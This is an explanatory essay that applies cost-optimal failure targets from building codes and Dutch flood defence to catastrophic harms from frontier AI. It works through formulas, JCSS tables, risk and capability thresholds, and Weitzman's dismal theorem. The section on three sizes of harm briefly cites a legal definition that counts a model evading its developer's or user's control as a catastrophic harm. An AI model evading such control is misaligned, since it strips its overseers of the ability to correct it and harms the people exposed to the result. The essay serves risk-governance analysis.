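# Whether Cost-Optimal Reliability Targets from Building Codes Can Be Applied to Catastrophic AI Harms

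## How building codes set failure targets, and what AI would change

Structural codes set how strong a building, bridge or tower has to be, and in many countries they have the force of law. They allow a small probability of collapse in each year of use, and a smaller one where a collapse would kill more people or destroy more property, so a hospital has to be safer than a barn. One way to choose the allowed probability is to weigh the cost of extra strength against the loss it would prevent.

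Developers of advanced AI and the governments that oversee them have begun to look for similar limits. At a 2024 summit in South Korea, sixteen companies promised to state the point at which severe risks from an AI model would become intolerable. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) report this promise in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* and add that companies did not then seem to have clear limits on the likelihood and severity of harm they would accept. Engineers have long had such limits and a method for calculating them. Whether the method also works for AI depends on what it assumes about buildings.

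### The accepted probability of collapse

A structure fails when the load on it exceeds what it can carry. Both vary, since some batches of concrete are weaker than others and some winters bring more snow than any on record. A designer can make failure rarer by adding material, but no finite amount rules it out. In *Risk Analysis in Civil Engineering*, Thoft-Christensen (2007) concludes that absolute safety is undesirable as well as unobtainable, because it would take infinite resources. His figures for Britain in the early 1970s show that ordinary practice had already made deaths from structural failure rare. Such failures killed about 14 people a year, roughly half of them on building sites, and the average person's yearly risk of dying in one was about 1 in 10 million. He suspected that spending another million on stronger buildings would save few lives compared with spending it on roads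 or health care.

A code's target failure probability is the highest yearly probability of failure it accepts. Engineers usually express it as a reliability index, β. The Joint Committee on Structural Safety (JCSS) drafted a model code as groundwork for official codes, and its chapter *Reliability* defines the index as β = −Φ⁻¹(P), where P is the probability of failure and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution. P is therefore the share of a bell curve that lies more than β standard deviations below its centre. A β of 4.2 corresponds to a yearly failure probability of about 1 in 100,000. A higher β means a safer structure, and near this value, raising β by half a point divides the probability by roughly ten.

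*Structural Safety Criteria* (Köhler, 2025) gives the example of a bar whose load varies by about a third around its average and whose material varies in strength by about a tenth. To reach a β of 3.8, which is a failure probability of about 7 in 100,000, the designer has to make the bar's average strength about 2.6 times the average load. If loads and strengths never varied, a factor barely above one would be enough.

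A β value means little without the period it covers. For homes and offices, the 2002 Eurocode, the European structural standard, recommends a β of 4.7 over one year and 3.8 over fifty years, as reported in *Economically Optimum Structural Design* by Holicky, Diamantidis and Sykora. Both values describe the same level of safety, because the small yearly chances of failure add up over fifty years. Figures from here on are yearly unless stated otherwise.

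### The barn, the office block and the hospital

Suppose a barn, an office block and a hospital each start with a 1 in 10,000 chance of collapsing in any year, and an engineer can divide that chance by ten as many times as she likes. Each tenfold reduction costs a fixed €25 a year for the barn, €1,400 for the office block and €8,000 for the hospital. Smaller reductions cost proportionately less, so halving the chance costs about three tenths as much. The total harm from one collapse, called the failure loss (H), is €100,000 for the barn, €60 million for the office block and €700 million for the hospital.

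The barn's expected loss is then €10 a year. Cutting the chance of failure tenfold would save €9 a year and cost €25, and even halving it would save €5 and cost about €7.50, so the engineer should leave the barn alone. For the office block, the first tenfold cut saves €5,400 a year for €1,400, but a second would save only €540 more, less than it costs. For the hospital, the first tenfold cut saves €63,000 a year. A second would save €6,300 but cost €8,000, so the engineer should only halve the chance again, which saves €3,500 a year for about €2,400. The engineer stops at about 1 in 10,000 for the barn, 1 in 100,000 for the office block and 1 in 200,000 for the hospital. Each of these is a cost-optimal target, the failure probability at which the cost of safety and the expected loss from failure have the lowest total.

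The sums are invented, but the three answers match the targets in JCSS's *Target Reliability* for these kinds of buildings when safety measures have a normal cost (the full table also covers other costs). To avoid repeating the calculation for every structure, code writers group structures into consequence classes by how much harm their failure would do. JCSS's lowest class includes farm buildings, silos and masts. The middle class includes offices, factories and apartment buildings, and the highest includes hospitals, theatres, high-rises and main bridges. A structure's class depends on the cost of building it plus the direct cost of its failure, divided by the cost of building it. Consequences are minor if this ratio is below about 2, moderate from 2 to 5, and large from 5 to 10. American practice uses similar categories. Palm Beach County in Florida, for example, puts farm buildings and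 minor storage in its lowest risk category, and places of public assembly for more than 300 people two categories higher.

Building codes state their reliability targets precisely but don't agree on them. Holicky and colleagues show that a β of 4.2 is the target for farm buildings in the 2002 Eurocode but for offices in the JCSS table, so the two differ tenfold in how often they allow an office to fail. Most national and regional codes do not explicitly consider the cost of safety measures, according to Vrouwenvelder, in *Target reliabilities in codes of practice*. Their writers judge roughly how bad a failure would be and choose a reasonable minimum. The newest Eurocode does include cost, according to Formichi (2025), in *EN 1990 ‘Eurocode’*, along with the possible consequences of failure, the way the structure would fail, and public aversion to failure, but it leaves the final choice of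 target to national authorities. Cost optimisation is therefore one reasoned way to set a target, but codes also rely a good deal on judgement and habit.

### Frontier AI and its safeguards

Frontier AI means general-purpose AI models and systems that can do a wide variety of tasks at least as well as the most advanced ones in existence. The systems covered by this definition change as the technology advances. When Koessler and colleagues used it in 2024, it covered GPT-4 and Claude 3. California's law on frontier models instead uses a fixed threshold. As Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* explains, the law applies to models whose training took more than 10²⁶ computational operations. According to Koessler and colleagues, much of the risk from frontier AI could come from a few decisions by the companies that build it, such as whether to begin a large training run or release a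 finished model.

A safeguard is any measure that lowers the probability or severity of harm from an AI system. Developers can train a model to resist misuse, filter its training data, monitor how people use it, or protect its files from theft. Delaying a release also counts, since a company that holds a model back for six months gains safety but loses time. Safeguards play the role that extra steel plays in the building calculation, but steel mostly makes collapse less likely. The nearest structural counterpart to a safeguard against severity is what the Eurocode calls robustness, the ability of a structure to withstand an unforeseen event without damage out of proportion to the cause. According to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Second key update* (2025), which presents the findings of independent experts, twelve companies published frameworks in 2025 for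 managing the risks of frontier AI, though they do not always implement them fully.

### Risk thresholds and capability thresholds

A risk threshold is a limit on the probability of harm of a given severity. Other industries have used such limits for decades. Koessler and colleagues cite the American aviation rule that failures which would prevent safe flight and landing should occur no more than once in a billion flight-hours, and the British nuclear rule that a risk of death to a member of the public above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable. For AI, a company or regulator might decide that releasing a model must not raise the chance of a cyberattack of a certain cost by more than a set number of percentage points. This is the closest AI counterpart to a target failure probability. It has the same weakness to a greater degree, because someone has to estimate the probability before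 comparing it with the limit.

A capability threshold, a level of AI ability that triggers required safeguards, avoids that estimate. For example, once a model can give useful instructions for making a biological weapon, the developer must add specified protections before going further. Ability is only a proxy for risk, because harm also depends on how many people want to misuse the model, whether they can get access to it, and how well society has prepared. But developers can test for ability, and most of them have chosen this approach. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by an AI evaluation group, finds capability thresholds in nine developers' policies. Koessler and colleagues recommend using risk thresholds as well, to help decide where to set the capability thresholds. Structural engineers already do something very similar. A designer in an ordinary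 office multiplies the permanent loads by 1.35 and the variable ones by 1.5 and checks that the structure still holds, without calculating a failure probability. Code writers consider that these factors meet a β of 3.8 over fifty years, on average and accurately enough. AI capability thresholds don't yet have such a link to a target probability. In 2024 Koessler and colleagues observed that companies setting capability thresholds seemed mostly to ask whether a capability could lead to large-scale harm, and hardly at all how likely it was to do so.

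### Three sizes of harm

The word "catastrophic" covers too wide a range of harms to be useful in a calculation. In California's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage. According to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*, the harm must come from a single incident in which the model gives expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades the control of its developer or user. The definition sets a minimum level of harm but no maximum, so it covers both an incident that seriously injures 51 people and one that causes human extinction.

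The method multiplies a probability by a loss, so its result depends heavily on how far above that floor a harm lies. Three sizes of harm need separate treatment.

The smallest is bounded catastrophe, in which many people die or billions of dollars are lost, but society can recover and informed people can agree on an upper limit to the damage. If a model helps someone sabotage a single chemical plant, for example, the number of people within reach of the toxic cloud limits the deaths, much as the number of seats does when a stadium roof collapses.

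The next category is catastrophe with no agreed upper limit. Society could still recover, but nobody can identify what would stop the damage at a particular size. Examples might include an engineered disease or an attack on software used in many power grids and hospitals. One expert may put the maximum at thousands of deaths and another at hundreds of millions, and neither has anything like a building's seating plan from which to work out the limit.

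Existential harm is human extinction or an irreversible loss of comparable size. It differs from the other two harms in kind as well as in scale, because society can recover from them.

### The conditions behind a cost-optimal target

The method gave sensible targets for the barn, the office block and the hospital because five unstated assumptions held for each of them. Whether it can set targets for AI depends on whether the same assumptions hold for AI harms, and the answer may differ with the size of the harm.

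1. The failure loss is finite, and someone can put a figure on it. Holicky and colleagues did so for the roof of a 4,000-seat stadium by adding up demolition, cancelled events and the expected deaths and injuries. They arrived at a range, between about €0.6 million and €7.5 million for a partial collapse. A wide range is still a range.

2. The loss can be made good. JCSS's targets rest on the assumption that after a failure the owner repairs the structure or builds it again, and that this goes on indefinitely. Some buildings already strain the assumption. Holický (2017), in *Reliability Required for Heritage Structures*, remarks that the historical and artistic value of old buildings is often hard to express in money, so that experts have to fall back on judgement.

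3. The loss falls on whoever sets the target. In Köhler (2025), in *Target Reliability II*, the decision maker is society as a whole. The public pays for stronger buildings through higher prices and rents, and the public is inside when they collapse, so one party has reason to weigh both sides of the sum honestly.

4. Someone can estimate the failure probability, and can estimate how far a given measure lowers it. This does not require a long list of collapsed hospitals. JCSS treats failure probabilities as degrees of belief, best estimates that may err in either direction, and admits that data are often scarce. But laboratories can break steel bars by the hundred, and weather stations have measured snow for generations. The targets also leave out failures due to human error, which engineers try to prevent by checking and inspection.

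5. The cost of safety binds everyone alike. Standards bodies in 34 countries have to adopt CEN's *Eurocode* (2023), the text issued by the European Committee for Standardization, and withdraw conflicting national standards by March 2028. Each state may still choose its own safety levels. Within a country, though, a builder who pays for the required strength does not lose the contract to a rival who may lawfully leave it out.

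## The calculation behind a cost-optimal target, and where codes stop using it

The engineer in the example found the targets for the barn, the office block and the hospital by trial. A short formula gives the same answers directly and makes it easier to see how the target changes as the failure loss becomes very large.

### From total cost to a target

The owner of a structure pays for the structure itself, pays extra to make it safer, and bears the loss if it fails. If failure has a probability P each year and costs H, her expected loss from failure is P × H a year.

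To weigh a yearly loss against money spent today, she has to turn it into a lump sum. At 3% interest, $100 in the bank pays $3 a year for ever, so an expected loss of $3 a year is equivalent to $100 now. The general rule is to divide the yearly loss by the discount rate, γ, which is the yearly rate at which future money counts for less than present money. (The loss goes on for ever because the sum assumes that she rebuilds after each failure.) This gives

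total cost = construction + safety spending + P × H / γ

Suppose that each further outlay of K divides the failure probability by e, the mathematical constant of about 2.72. K is then the marginal safety cost. Any fixed factor would do, but e gives the simplest formula, and dividing the probability by ten costs 2.3 times K. One hundredth of an outlay costs K/100 and cuts the expected loss by about one hundredth of PH/γ. The owner therefore gains by spending more as long as PH/γ is larger than K, and loses by it once PH/γ is smaller. Total cost is lowest where the two are equal, so the cost-optimal target is

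P* = γK/H

The cost of construction has dropped out, because the owner pays it at every level of safety.

With a discount rate of 3%, a K of $10,000 and an H of $50 million, the target is 0.03 × 10,000 / 50,000,000, or 6 in a million a year, which is a β of about 4.4. The formula also reproduces the earlier answers. For the office block, a tenfold cut in the failure probability cost €1,400 a year, so a cut by a factor of e costs about €608 a year. This is already a yearly sum, so it replaces γK, and dividing it by the loss of €60 million gives 1 in 100,000 again.

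At the optimum, PH/γ equals K, so the remaining expected loss doesn't depend on H. In the dollar example it is $300 a year, or $10,000 as a lump sum. If H were a thousand times larger, at $50 billion, the target would fall to 6 in a billion and the remaining expected loss would still be $10,000. Reaching that target would take about seven more outlays. On these assumptions, the thousandfold larger loss adds only $69,000 to the total cost. This result depends on K staying at $10,000 as the target falls, even at failure probabilities that nobody has ever observed.

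In *Reliability requirements for structural engineering decision making*, Köhler (2020) sets out a fuller version of the calculation for buildings, taken from the engineer Rüdiger Rackwitz. It accounts for owners also replacing buildings that are merely obsolete, and paying for the extra strength again each time. If a building lasts 50 years on average, this adds 2 percentage points to the 3% discount rate, and the target in the example rises from 6 to 10 in a million. The discount rate itself has just as direct an effect. Köhler puts the rate for society as a whole at roughly 2% to 5%, and going from the bottom of that range to the top makes the simple target two and a half times laxer.

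He also points out that only the average value of H affects the optimum. A loss that is always $50 million leads to the same target as one that is usually nothing but occasionally $50 billion, if their averages are equal. This is convenient for an office block, since the engineer can ignore the spread of possible losses. Ignoring the spread would be much harder to justify for a harm whose average depends almost entirely on its rarest and worst cases.

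### The nine targets of the JCSS

The standard targets also come from Rackwitz's calculation. *Effect of Decision Parameter Efficiency on Target Reliability* (Way, de Koker and Viljoen, 2022) traces generic cost-optimal targets to a paper he published in 2000. JCSS applied cost-benefit analysis to simple example structures and arranged the results in a table by consequence class and relative cost of safety. According to Köhler, the same table appears in the international standard ISO 2394, *General principles on reliability for structures* (2015). The ratio in each of the table's headings is total cost, including the cost of failure, divided by construction cost.

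| Relative cost of safety | Minor consequences (ratio below about 2) | Moderate consequences (2 to 5) | Large consequences (5 to 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | β 3.1 (1 in 1,000) | β 3.3 (1 in 2,000) | β 3.7 (1 in 10,000) |
| Normal | β 3.7 (1 in 10,000) | β 4.2 (1 in 100,000) | β 4.4 (1 in 200,000) |
| Small | β 4.2 (1 in 100,000) | β 4.4 (1 in 200,000) | β 4.7 (1 in 1,000,000) |

The targets in the table vary much as the formula predicts. Way and colleagues put the cost of raising the ratio of average strength to average load by one at 5% of the basic construction cost in the top row, 0.5% in the middle and 0.05% at the bottom. Safety is a hundred times cheaper at the bottom than at the top, and the bottom target in every column is a hundred times stricter than the top one. From left to right, the typical cost of failure that Way and colleagues give rises from 1 to 7.5 times the cost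 of construction, and the targets become 10 to 20 times stricter. That is somewhat more than the formula predicts, but the table's entries are coarse and JCSS calls them tentative.

Choosing the row is harder than choosing the column. Köhler argues that without a clear definition of the relative cost of safety, any choice of target remains ambiguous. A mistake of one row changes the accepted failure probability by a factor of 2 to 50.

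Even the right cell may not suit a particular structure. The generic calculation assumes that strength rises in proportion to whatever the designer adds, as when she puts more steel into a concrete beam. But the strength of a round steel rod rises with the square of its radius, and a slender column's resistance to buckling rises with the fourth power of its diameter, so extra safety is cheaper than the calculation assumes. Way and colleagues found that the optimal β for such cases could be up to 0.7 higher, which at these levels means a failure probability more than ten times lower. Their numbers are first estimates, but they come from ordinary beams, rods and columns, whose mechanics engineers know well. Nobody has a comparable curve for how the risk from an AI model falls as a developer spends more on testing or monitoring.

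### A minimum for the protection of life

The optimisation counts a death as one more cost within H. JCSS concedes that this works best when economic losses dominate, and that the right level of reliability becomes controversial when many lives are at stake. Fischer, Barnardo-Viljoen and colleagues (2019) argue in *Optimal and acceptable reliabilities for structural design* that meeting the JCSS targets does not guarantee an acceptable level of safety for the people inside, because the targets come from minimising monetary costs. ISO 2394 therefore combines the economic targets with minimum reliabilities, which rest on the framework Fischer and colleagues describe.

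The minimum is based on the principle that society should pay for any measure that saves a life for less than V, the amount society is willing to spend to save one. If a failure is expected to kill N people and the marginal safety cost is constant, the highest acceptable failure probability is γK/(N × V). This is the earlier formula with the value of the lives at risk in place of the whole failure loss.

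For the United States, Köhler gives a V of about $2.8 million at a discount rate of 3%. If a failure of the $50 million structure would kill ten people, the life-safety limit is about 11 in a million, and the economic target of 6 in a million already meets it. If it would kill forty, the limit is below 3 in a million and overrides the economic target. That happens only because an H of $50 million is too low, since forty deaths at $2.8 million each come to more than $110 million. If an owner counts every death at society's value and uses society's discount rate, the economic target will always meet the limit.

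The life-safety minimum matters more when a private owner makes the calculation, because private decision makers, Köhler notes, typically use a higher discount rate. At 8%, the owner's optimum for the same structure is 16 in a million, which is too lax to meet the minimum even if only ten people would die. Köhler allows owners to optimise at their own rate, but the life-safety check must use society's. The same rule could apply to an AI company, which may care far more about the next two years than the public does.

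The minimum offers less protection than its name suggests because it depends on K. If safety becomes ten times more expensive, the highest acceptable failure probability also rises tenfold, whereas an absolute ceiling applies whatever it costs to meet. The minimum also depends on national income. Köhler's V for Mali is $48,000, so the formula would let an identical building with identical safety costs fail about 59 times as often there as in the United States. Köhler insists that V measures what a society can afford, not what a person's life is worth. A country can reasonably use such a figure for its own buildings, but it is a poor guide for an AI system that a company develops in one country and whose failure could kill people in many others.

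### Where the codes hand over to other methods

The JCSS table ends at a ratio of 10. If the ratio is higher and the absolute loss is also large, JCSS regards the consequences as extreme and recommends a full cost-benefit analysis. It adds that the conclusion might be not to build the structure at all.

The formula for P* could never lead to that conclusion, because it doesn't include the benefits of having the structure. It only gives a target for how safe to make a structure that somebody has already decided to build, and it gives one for any finite H, however large. A full cost-benefit analysis also counts the benefits and compares the best available design with having no structure.

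The difference matters most when affordable safety measures run out. Suppose again that H is $50 billion, and that no measure at any price can bring the failure probability below 1 in a million a year, so the formula's target of 6 in a billion is unattainable. The expected loss is then at least $50,000 a year, or about $1.7 million as a lump sum, compared with a lump sum of $10,000 at the target. If the structure's benefits do not cover this loss as well as its other costs, nobody should build it.

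AI developers could easily exceed the table's range. For a model that costs $1 billion to develop, a failure that does $1 billion of damage (the financial floor in California's definition of catastrophic risk) gives a ratio of 2, well within the table. With $10 billion of damage, the ratio is 11, and the developer would have to carry out the full analysis, which might show that it should not build the model. For a model that costs only $10 million, even the $1 billion failure gives a ratio of 101. So the JCSS table provides targets that a developer could borrow for only the smallest catastrophic harms.

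Other standards have similar limits. ISO intends its principles to cover most buildings, infrastructure and civil engineering works, but says that cases with potentially extreme consequences need "specific adaptation and detailing", such as the structures of nuclear power plants, and offshore oil and gas facilities in highly sensitive environments. Köhler explains that the standard assigns fixed safety factors to ordinary designs, a reliability target to designs with unusual uncertainties, and what ISO describes as a risk-informed decision to designs with exceptional consequences. For such a decision, analysts model the particular case and its consequences, and the decision maker uses their results without following them mechanically. Köhler warns that this takes a great deal of expertise.

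CEN stated in the scope of the 2002 Eurocode that special works such as nuclear installations and dams might need provisions beyond the Eurocodes. The 2023 edition omits that sentence from its scope. Formichi reports that it also has five consequence classes instead of three, with CC4 added at the top and CC0 at the bottom. For CC0, designers may use either the Eurocodes or other rules. CC4 is for structures whose failure would be worse than that of a hospital or a main bridge, but adding the class does not by itself make the probability of such failures easier to calculate.

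European code writers have been wary of optimisation for ordinary structures too. According to a background report on the Eurocodes quoted by Formichi, deriving the safety factors by minimising cost would lower the factor for permanent loads from 1.35 to 1.20, but raise the factor for snow from 1.5 to 2.35 and the one for wind to 1.94. The report advises caution because the theoretical basis is open to question, buildings have no unsatisfactory track record to correct, and the economic consequences could be far-reaching. The code writers could rely on decades of experience with standing buildings instead of the calculation. A regulator of frontier AI would have the same reasons to doubt the calculation, but no comparable experience to rely on.

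### Dutch flood defence

The Netherlands has used the calculation on a larger scale than any building code. On 1 February 1953 a storm flood broke the southwestern dikes in 67 places and killed more than 1,800 people. Engineers had traditionally built dikes to withstand the highest flood on record. After the flood, the government appointed the Delta Committee to prevent another disaster, and the committee's advisers included the Mathematical Centre in Amsterdam. In *Economic Decision Problems for Flood Prevention* (1956), David van Dantzig of the Centre looked for the dike height that would minimise the sum of building costs and expected losses from future floods.

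Dikes suit the formula unusually well. Water levels at Hook of Holland since 1888 showed that each fixed increase in height made a high tide rarer by the same factor. Each extra metre of dike also cost about the same over the range that mattered. Spending a given amount more therefore always cut the probability of a flood by the same proportion, as the definition of K requires.

TU Delft's *Optimization Example* repeats the calculation with the committee's figures for South Holland. Raising the dikes by 33 centimetres divided the flood probability by e. At 40.1 million guilders a metre, that raise cost about 13 million guilders, which is K. A flood would have cost 24.2 billion guilders. The discount rate was only 1.5% because van Dantzig subtracted the growth rate of the wealth behind the dikes from the ordinary interest rate. The optimal flood probability was about 1 in 125,000 a year, which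 required raising the dikes from 3.25 to 5.83 metres.

Van Dantzig doubted whether expected loss was the right thing to minimise when a country faces so few risks of this size, since an average is meaningful only over a long run of similar cases. He also found it hard to see why the safety of later generations should depend so heavily on the interest rate at one haphazardly chosen moment. To allow for lives lost and for the shock and disorder of a flood, he multiplied the material loss by a more or less arbitrary factor, and said that the responsible authorities, not scientists, should choose it. He also sketched how the loss might grow with the flooded area. It would jump at some unknown point where the country lacked the means to reclaim the land, then level off where the country could no longer exist as a nation. He could not estimate the probability or the cost of such a flood, and left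 it out of the formula.

The politicians settled on 1 in 10,000 a year for South Holland, about twelve times laxer than the optimum. Their limit applied to the water level that the dikes had to withstand. Engineers expected actual floods to be rarer still, but according to TU Delft, later analysis showed the opposite. Van Dantzig's optimisation was correct for the one kind of failure it included, water running over the top of a dike, but the ground in and under a dike can also give way. Some river dikes designed to withstand a water level with a 1 in 1,250 chance of occurring each year turned out to have a flood probability of around 1 in 100 a year.

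According to Kind (2014), in *Economically efficient flood protection standards for the Netherlands*, the first Delta Committee weighed costs against benefits only for the area that includes Amsterdam, Rotterdam and The Hague. It then set standards for the rest of the coast by comparing potential damage, without considering the cost of protection there. In 2008 a second Delta Committee recommended making every standard at least ten times stricter, again without weighing costs against benefits.

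The government then commissioned one for the whole country. Kind describes a model that minimises the combined cost of dikes and floods over 300 years, using a discount rate of 5.5% and allowing for economic growth and climate change. In his results, the optimal standard depends heavily on the cost of safety. A flood in 2050 would cause about €71 billion of damage in the Betuwe, a large river area, and about €6.6 billion in Zutphen. Yet the optimal standard is about three times stricter for Zutphen, at 1 in 8,700 a year against 1 in 2,700, because a tenfold cut in flood probability costs €35 million there and €850 million in the Betuwe, which has much longer dikes.

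Across 73 cases, the optimal standard is roughly a 1 in N chance of flooding, where N is 38 times the flood damage divided by the cost of a tenfold cut in flood probability. This rule gives 1 in 3,200 for the Betuwe and 1 in 7,200 for Zutphen, close to the full model's results. The rule is the formula P* = γK/H with a discount rate of about 6%, so the basic form of van Dantzig's calculation still predicted the results after six decades of substantial refinement.

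Eijgenraam's *From optimal to practical safety standards for dike-ring areas* shows that when the economy grows, the optimal flood probability changes over time. Under some conditions, the best policy keeps the expected yearly loss within a constant range, so the accepted probability has to fall as wealth accumulates behind the dikes. A fixed failure probability for an AI system would likewise become outdated as more people and businesses came to depend on the system.

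The inputs were uncertain. Kind's study valued each life at about €7 million, based on surveys of what households would pay for safety, and intangible losses such as deaths and injuries made up about 30% of the total damage. It added a premium of 8% to material damage because households dislike large risks. This premium assumed that the government would compensate 75% of flood losses, which no law requires. With 50% compensation, it would have been 41%. When Kind varied all the uncertain inputs together, the 80% confidence interval for the optimum typically spanned a factor of five, so a best estimate of 1 in 2,000 could mean anything from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 5,000. However, the ranking of areas hardly changed, which was enough to show that the rivers needed more protection and that many coastal standards were already relatively high.

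The second committee's tenfold increase would have required about €11.5 billion of dike improvements, according to *Economically Efficient Standards to Protect the Netherlands Against Flooding* (Eijgenraam, Kind and colleagues, 2014). Eijgenraam and colleagues found that stricter standards were worthwhile in only three critical regions, and limiting the increase to those regions saved about €7.8 billion. The responsible minister of state accepted their results in 2012 as a basis for legislation, and the new standards took effect on 1 January 2017, according to the Delta Programme's *Delta Decision*. The new standards limit the probability of a flood, whereas the old ones set only the water level that a dike must withstand. Dutch Water Sector, a trade news site, reports separate standards for more than 200 stretches of dike, from 1 in 300 a year in rural areas to 1 in 1,000,000 where a breach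 would be most critical.

Limits on the risk of death, rather than the economic optimum, set some of these numbers. The law limits each resident's risk of dying in a flood to 1 in 100,000 a year, according to Delta Programme's *New flood risk management standards bill passed by House of Representatives* (2016). If a flood would kill 1 in 100 of the people living in an area, that area may flood no more than once in 1,000 years on average. Another criterion covers floods that would kill many people at once. The textbook chapter *Derivation of new safety standards in the Netherlands* explains that the strictest of the economic, individual and group criteria set the standard for each stretch of dike. The individual limit applies to everyone behind a primary flood defence, however much the dike costs, so it is an absolute ceiling on risk, unlike ISO's minimum. A thinly populated polder can therefore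 have stronger dikes than the economic calculation would have given it.

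## When the size of the loss has no agreed upper limit

Van Dantzig's formula excludes any flood from which the Netherlands would never recover, because he could not estimate its cost. For some AI harms, outcomes with no recovery might account for most of the failure loss.

People often call a loss with no agreed upper limit unbounded. They may mean that the loss is infinite, that it is finite but nobody knows its size to within many orders of magnitude, or that no sum of money can express it. Each meaning affects the cost-optimal target differently. That target is P* = γK/H, where γ is the discount rate, K the marginal safety cost and H the failure loss.

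### Infinite, unknown or beyond price

If H is infinite, P* is zero, which no safeguard can achieve. The calculation also can't help a developer choose between two imperfect safeguards, because a 1 in 10 chance of an infinite loss and a 1 in a billion chance of one have the same infinite expected loss.

A finite but very uncertain loss still gives a target. Suppose an engineered disease might kill either 5,000 or 500 million people, each death counts as a $10 million loss, the discount rate is 3%, and K is $10 billion. With 5,000 deaths, the loss H is $50 billion and the target is 6 in 1,000 a year. With 500 million deaths, H is $5,000 trillion and the target is 6 in 100 million a year.

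The formula uses only the average of H, but here the average depends almost entirely on the worst case. If there is a 1% chance that an outbreak would be the larger one, the target is 6 in a million. If the chance is 0.1%, the target is ten times laxer. Two experts who disagree only about the probability of the larger outbreak could therefore recommend very different targets. Their budgets would differ less, because each further $10 billion divides the risk by the same factor. Starting from a risk of 1 in 100, the laxest of these targets costs about $5 billion to reach and the strictest about $120 billion.

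Some people hold that no sum of money could stand for the end of humanity. H is then undefined, so the formula can't produce a target. They can choose a target on other grounds, but anyone can then solve the formula for the H that would have led to it. With the same discount rate and K, a target of 1 in a million a year for human extinction corresponds to an H of $300 trillion, or $37,500 for each of eight billion people. They need not accept that figure, but they would still have to explain why they stopped at that target when spending another $10 billion would have removed almost two thirds of the remaining risk.

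### Eight billion lives at $10 million each

American agencies value a life at about $10 million when deciding which safety rules are worth their cost, according to Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* At that value, eight billion lives come to $8 × 10¹⁶, hundreds of times what the world produces in a year. Nobody could pay that much, but the figure can still be used to value small changes in the probability of that loss.

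As before, the discount rate is 3% and K is $10 billion, though all the inputs in this example are illustrative. The target is 0.03 × 10¹⁰ / (8 × 10¹⁶), or about 4 in a billion a year. If the risk starts at 1 in 100, it has to fall by a factor of about 2.7 million. That takes nearly fifteen outlays of $10 billion, or $148 billion in all, so the optimal spending can be finite and affordable even when the potential loss is extinction.

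The doubtful assumption is that the fifteenth $10 billion works as well as the first. Suppose instead that the risk falls only in inverse proportion to spending, so that it is 1 in 100 at $10 billion, 1 in 200 at $20 billion and 1 in 1,000 at $100 billion. If S is total spending in dollars, the yearly risk is 10⁸/S, and

total cost = S + (10⁸/S) × H/γ

The cost is lowest where the two terms are equal, when S is about $16 trillion. The optimal risk is then about 6 in a million a year. The formula for P* still holds, but K has grown with spending to $16 trillion at the optimum, instead of $10 billion.

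| Failure loss (H) | Each $10 billion divides the risk by e | Risk falls in inverse proportion to spending |
|---|---|---|
| $8 × 10¹³ (8 million deaths) | 4 in a million, for $79 billion | 2 in 10,000, for $516 billion |
| $8 × 10¹⁶ (8 billion deaths) | 4 in a billion, for $148 billion | 6 in a million, for $16 trillion |
| $8 × 10¹⁹ (a thousand times more) | 4 in a trillion, for $217 billion | 2 in 10 million, for $516 trillion |

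A thousandfold increase in H adds $69 billion to the cost in the middle column but multiplies the cost by 32 in the right-hand column, where the last entry is several times the world's yearly output. Nobody could spend that much, so the practical question would be whether to build the system at all. In the middle row, changing only the returns to safety spending makes the target 1,600 times laxer, as dividing H by 1,600 would. We therefore can't settle much by debating how to value extinction unless we also know how quickly the returns to safety spending diminish.

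The evidence on returns consists mostly of models. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) considers an AI company that divides its computing power among customers, safety research and research on stronger models during 18 months of very rapid progress. When the company moves computing power from customers to safety research, most of it early on, customers lose 11.5% of the services they would have had in that period. The probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 51% in one scenario and from 25% to 14% in another. Gan describes these as conditional scenarios built from risk judgements, so they are not measurements of K. Still, in both scenarios a substantial sacrifice reduces the probability by less than half, while the first calculation above assumed a reduction by a factor of millions.

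### Weitzman's dismal theorem

The economist Martin Weitzman gave the best-known argument that a very uncertain loss can behave like an infinite one. *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (Weitzman 2009) asks what happens to cost-benefit analysis when people cannot learn from experience how bad the worst outcomes might be. The paper is about climate change, but it lists "runaway computer systems" among about half a dozen other dangers whose worst cases might be comparable.

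His model has two periods, the present and about two centuries later. It measures welfare by consumption, meaning what people have to live on after climate damage. An extra dollar is worth more to people when they are poor, and relative risk aversion measures how much more. Halving someone's consumption doubles the value of an extra dollar to them if relative risk aversion is 1, and quadruples it if relative risk aversion is 2.

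The theorem has three conditions. Relative risk aversion must stay above zero however poor people become. Nobody may know for certain how widely future outcomes spread around their average. And people must learn about the spread from a finite number of observations, having begun without firmly ruling out very large values. (In the mathematics, the initial weight on a spread s is proportional to s⁻ᵏ, which shrinks only gradually as s grows.)

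If people knew the spread of possible outcomes, ruinous ones might be rare enough to ignore. Since they don't, they have to average over every spread that is still possible, and the large ones produce a fat tail, meaning that extreme outcomes are much more likely than under a bell curve. As disasters get larger, their probability falls only as a power of their size, while the value of an extra dollar to the impoverished survivors rises exponentially. The rise eventually outpaces the fall, so the expected value of that dollar has no limit. Society should then be willing to give up any amount today for one guaranteed unit of consumption in the future. More observations make the tail thinner, but no finite number of them changes this conclusion.

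To avoid acting on an infinite number, Weitzman set a floor under consumption, below which society in effect dies, and tied it to the value society places on its own survival. As that value rises, the floor drops and the value of a guaranteed unit of future consumption grows without limit. In his numerical example, survival is worth 1,000 times a person's yearly consumption, relative risk aversion is 2, and the chance of a life-ending catastrophe is 0.5%. Society would give up about 83% of its consumption to remove that chance. If survival is worth only 100 times yearly consumption, roughly the ordinary value of one person's life, the same formula gives 33%. Weitzman thought we could at best hope to know the value of survival to within about a factor of ten.

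He allowed one exception to the theorem, for cases where strong prior knowledge limits the total damage. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to sabotage at a single chemical plant. He also worried less about asteroids, because astronomers can study their orbits and past collisions, and about genetically modified crops, because countless mutations have already undergone natural selection. Frontier AI has no comparable record or natural experiment, so his argument applies to an AI catastrophe with no agreed upper limit on damage at least as well as it did to climate change.

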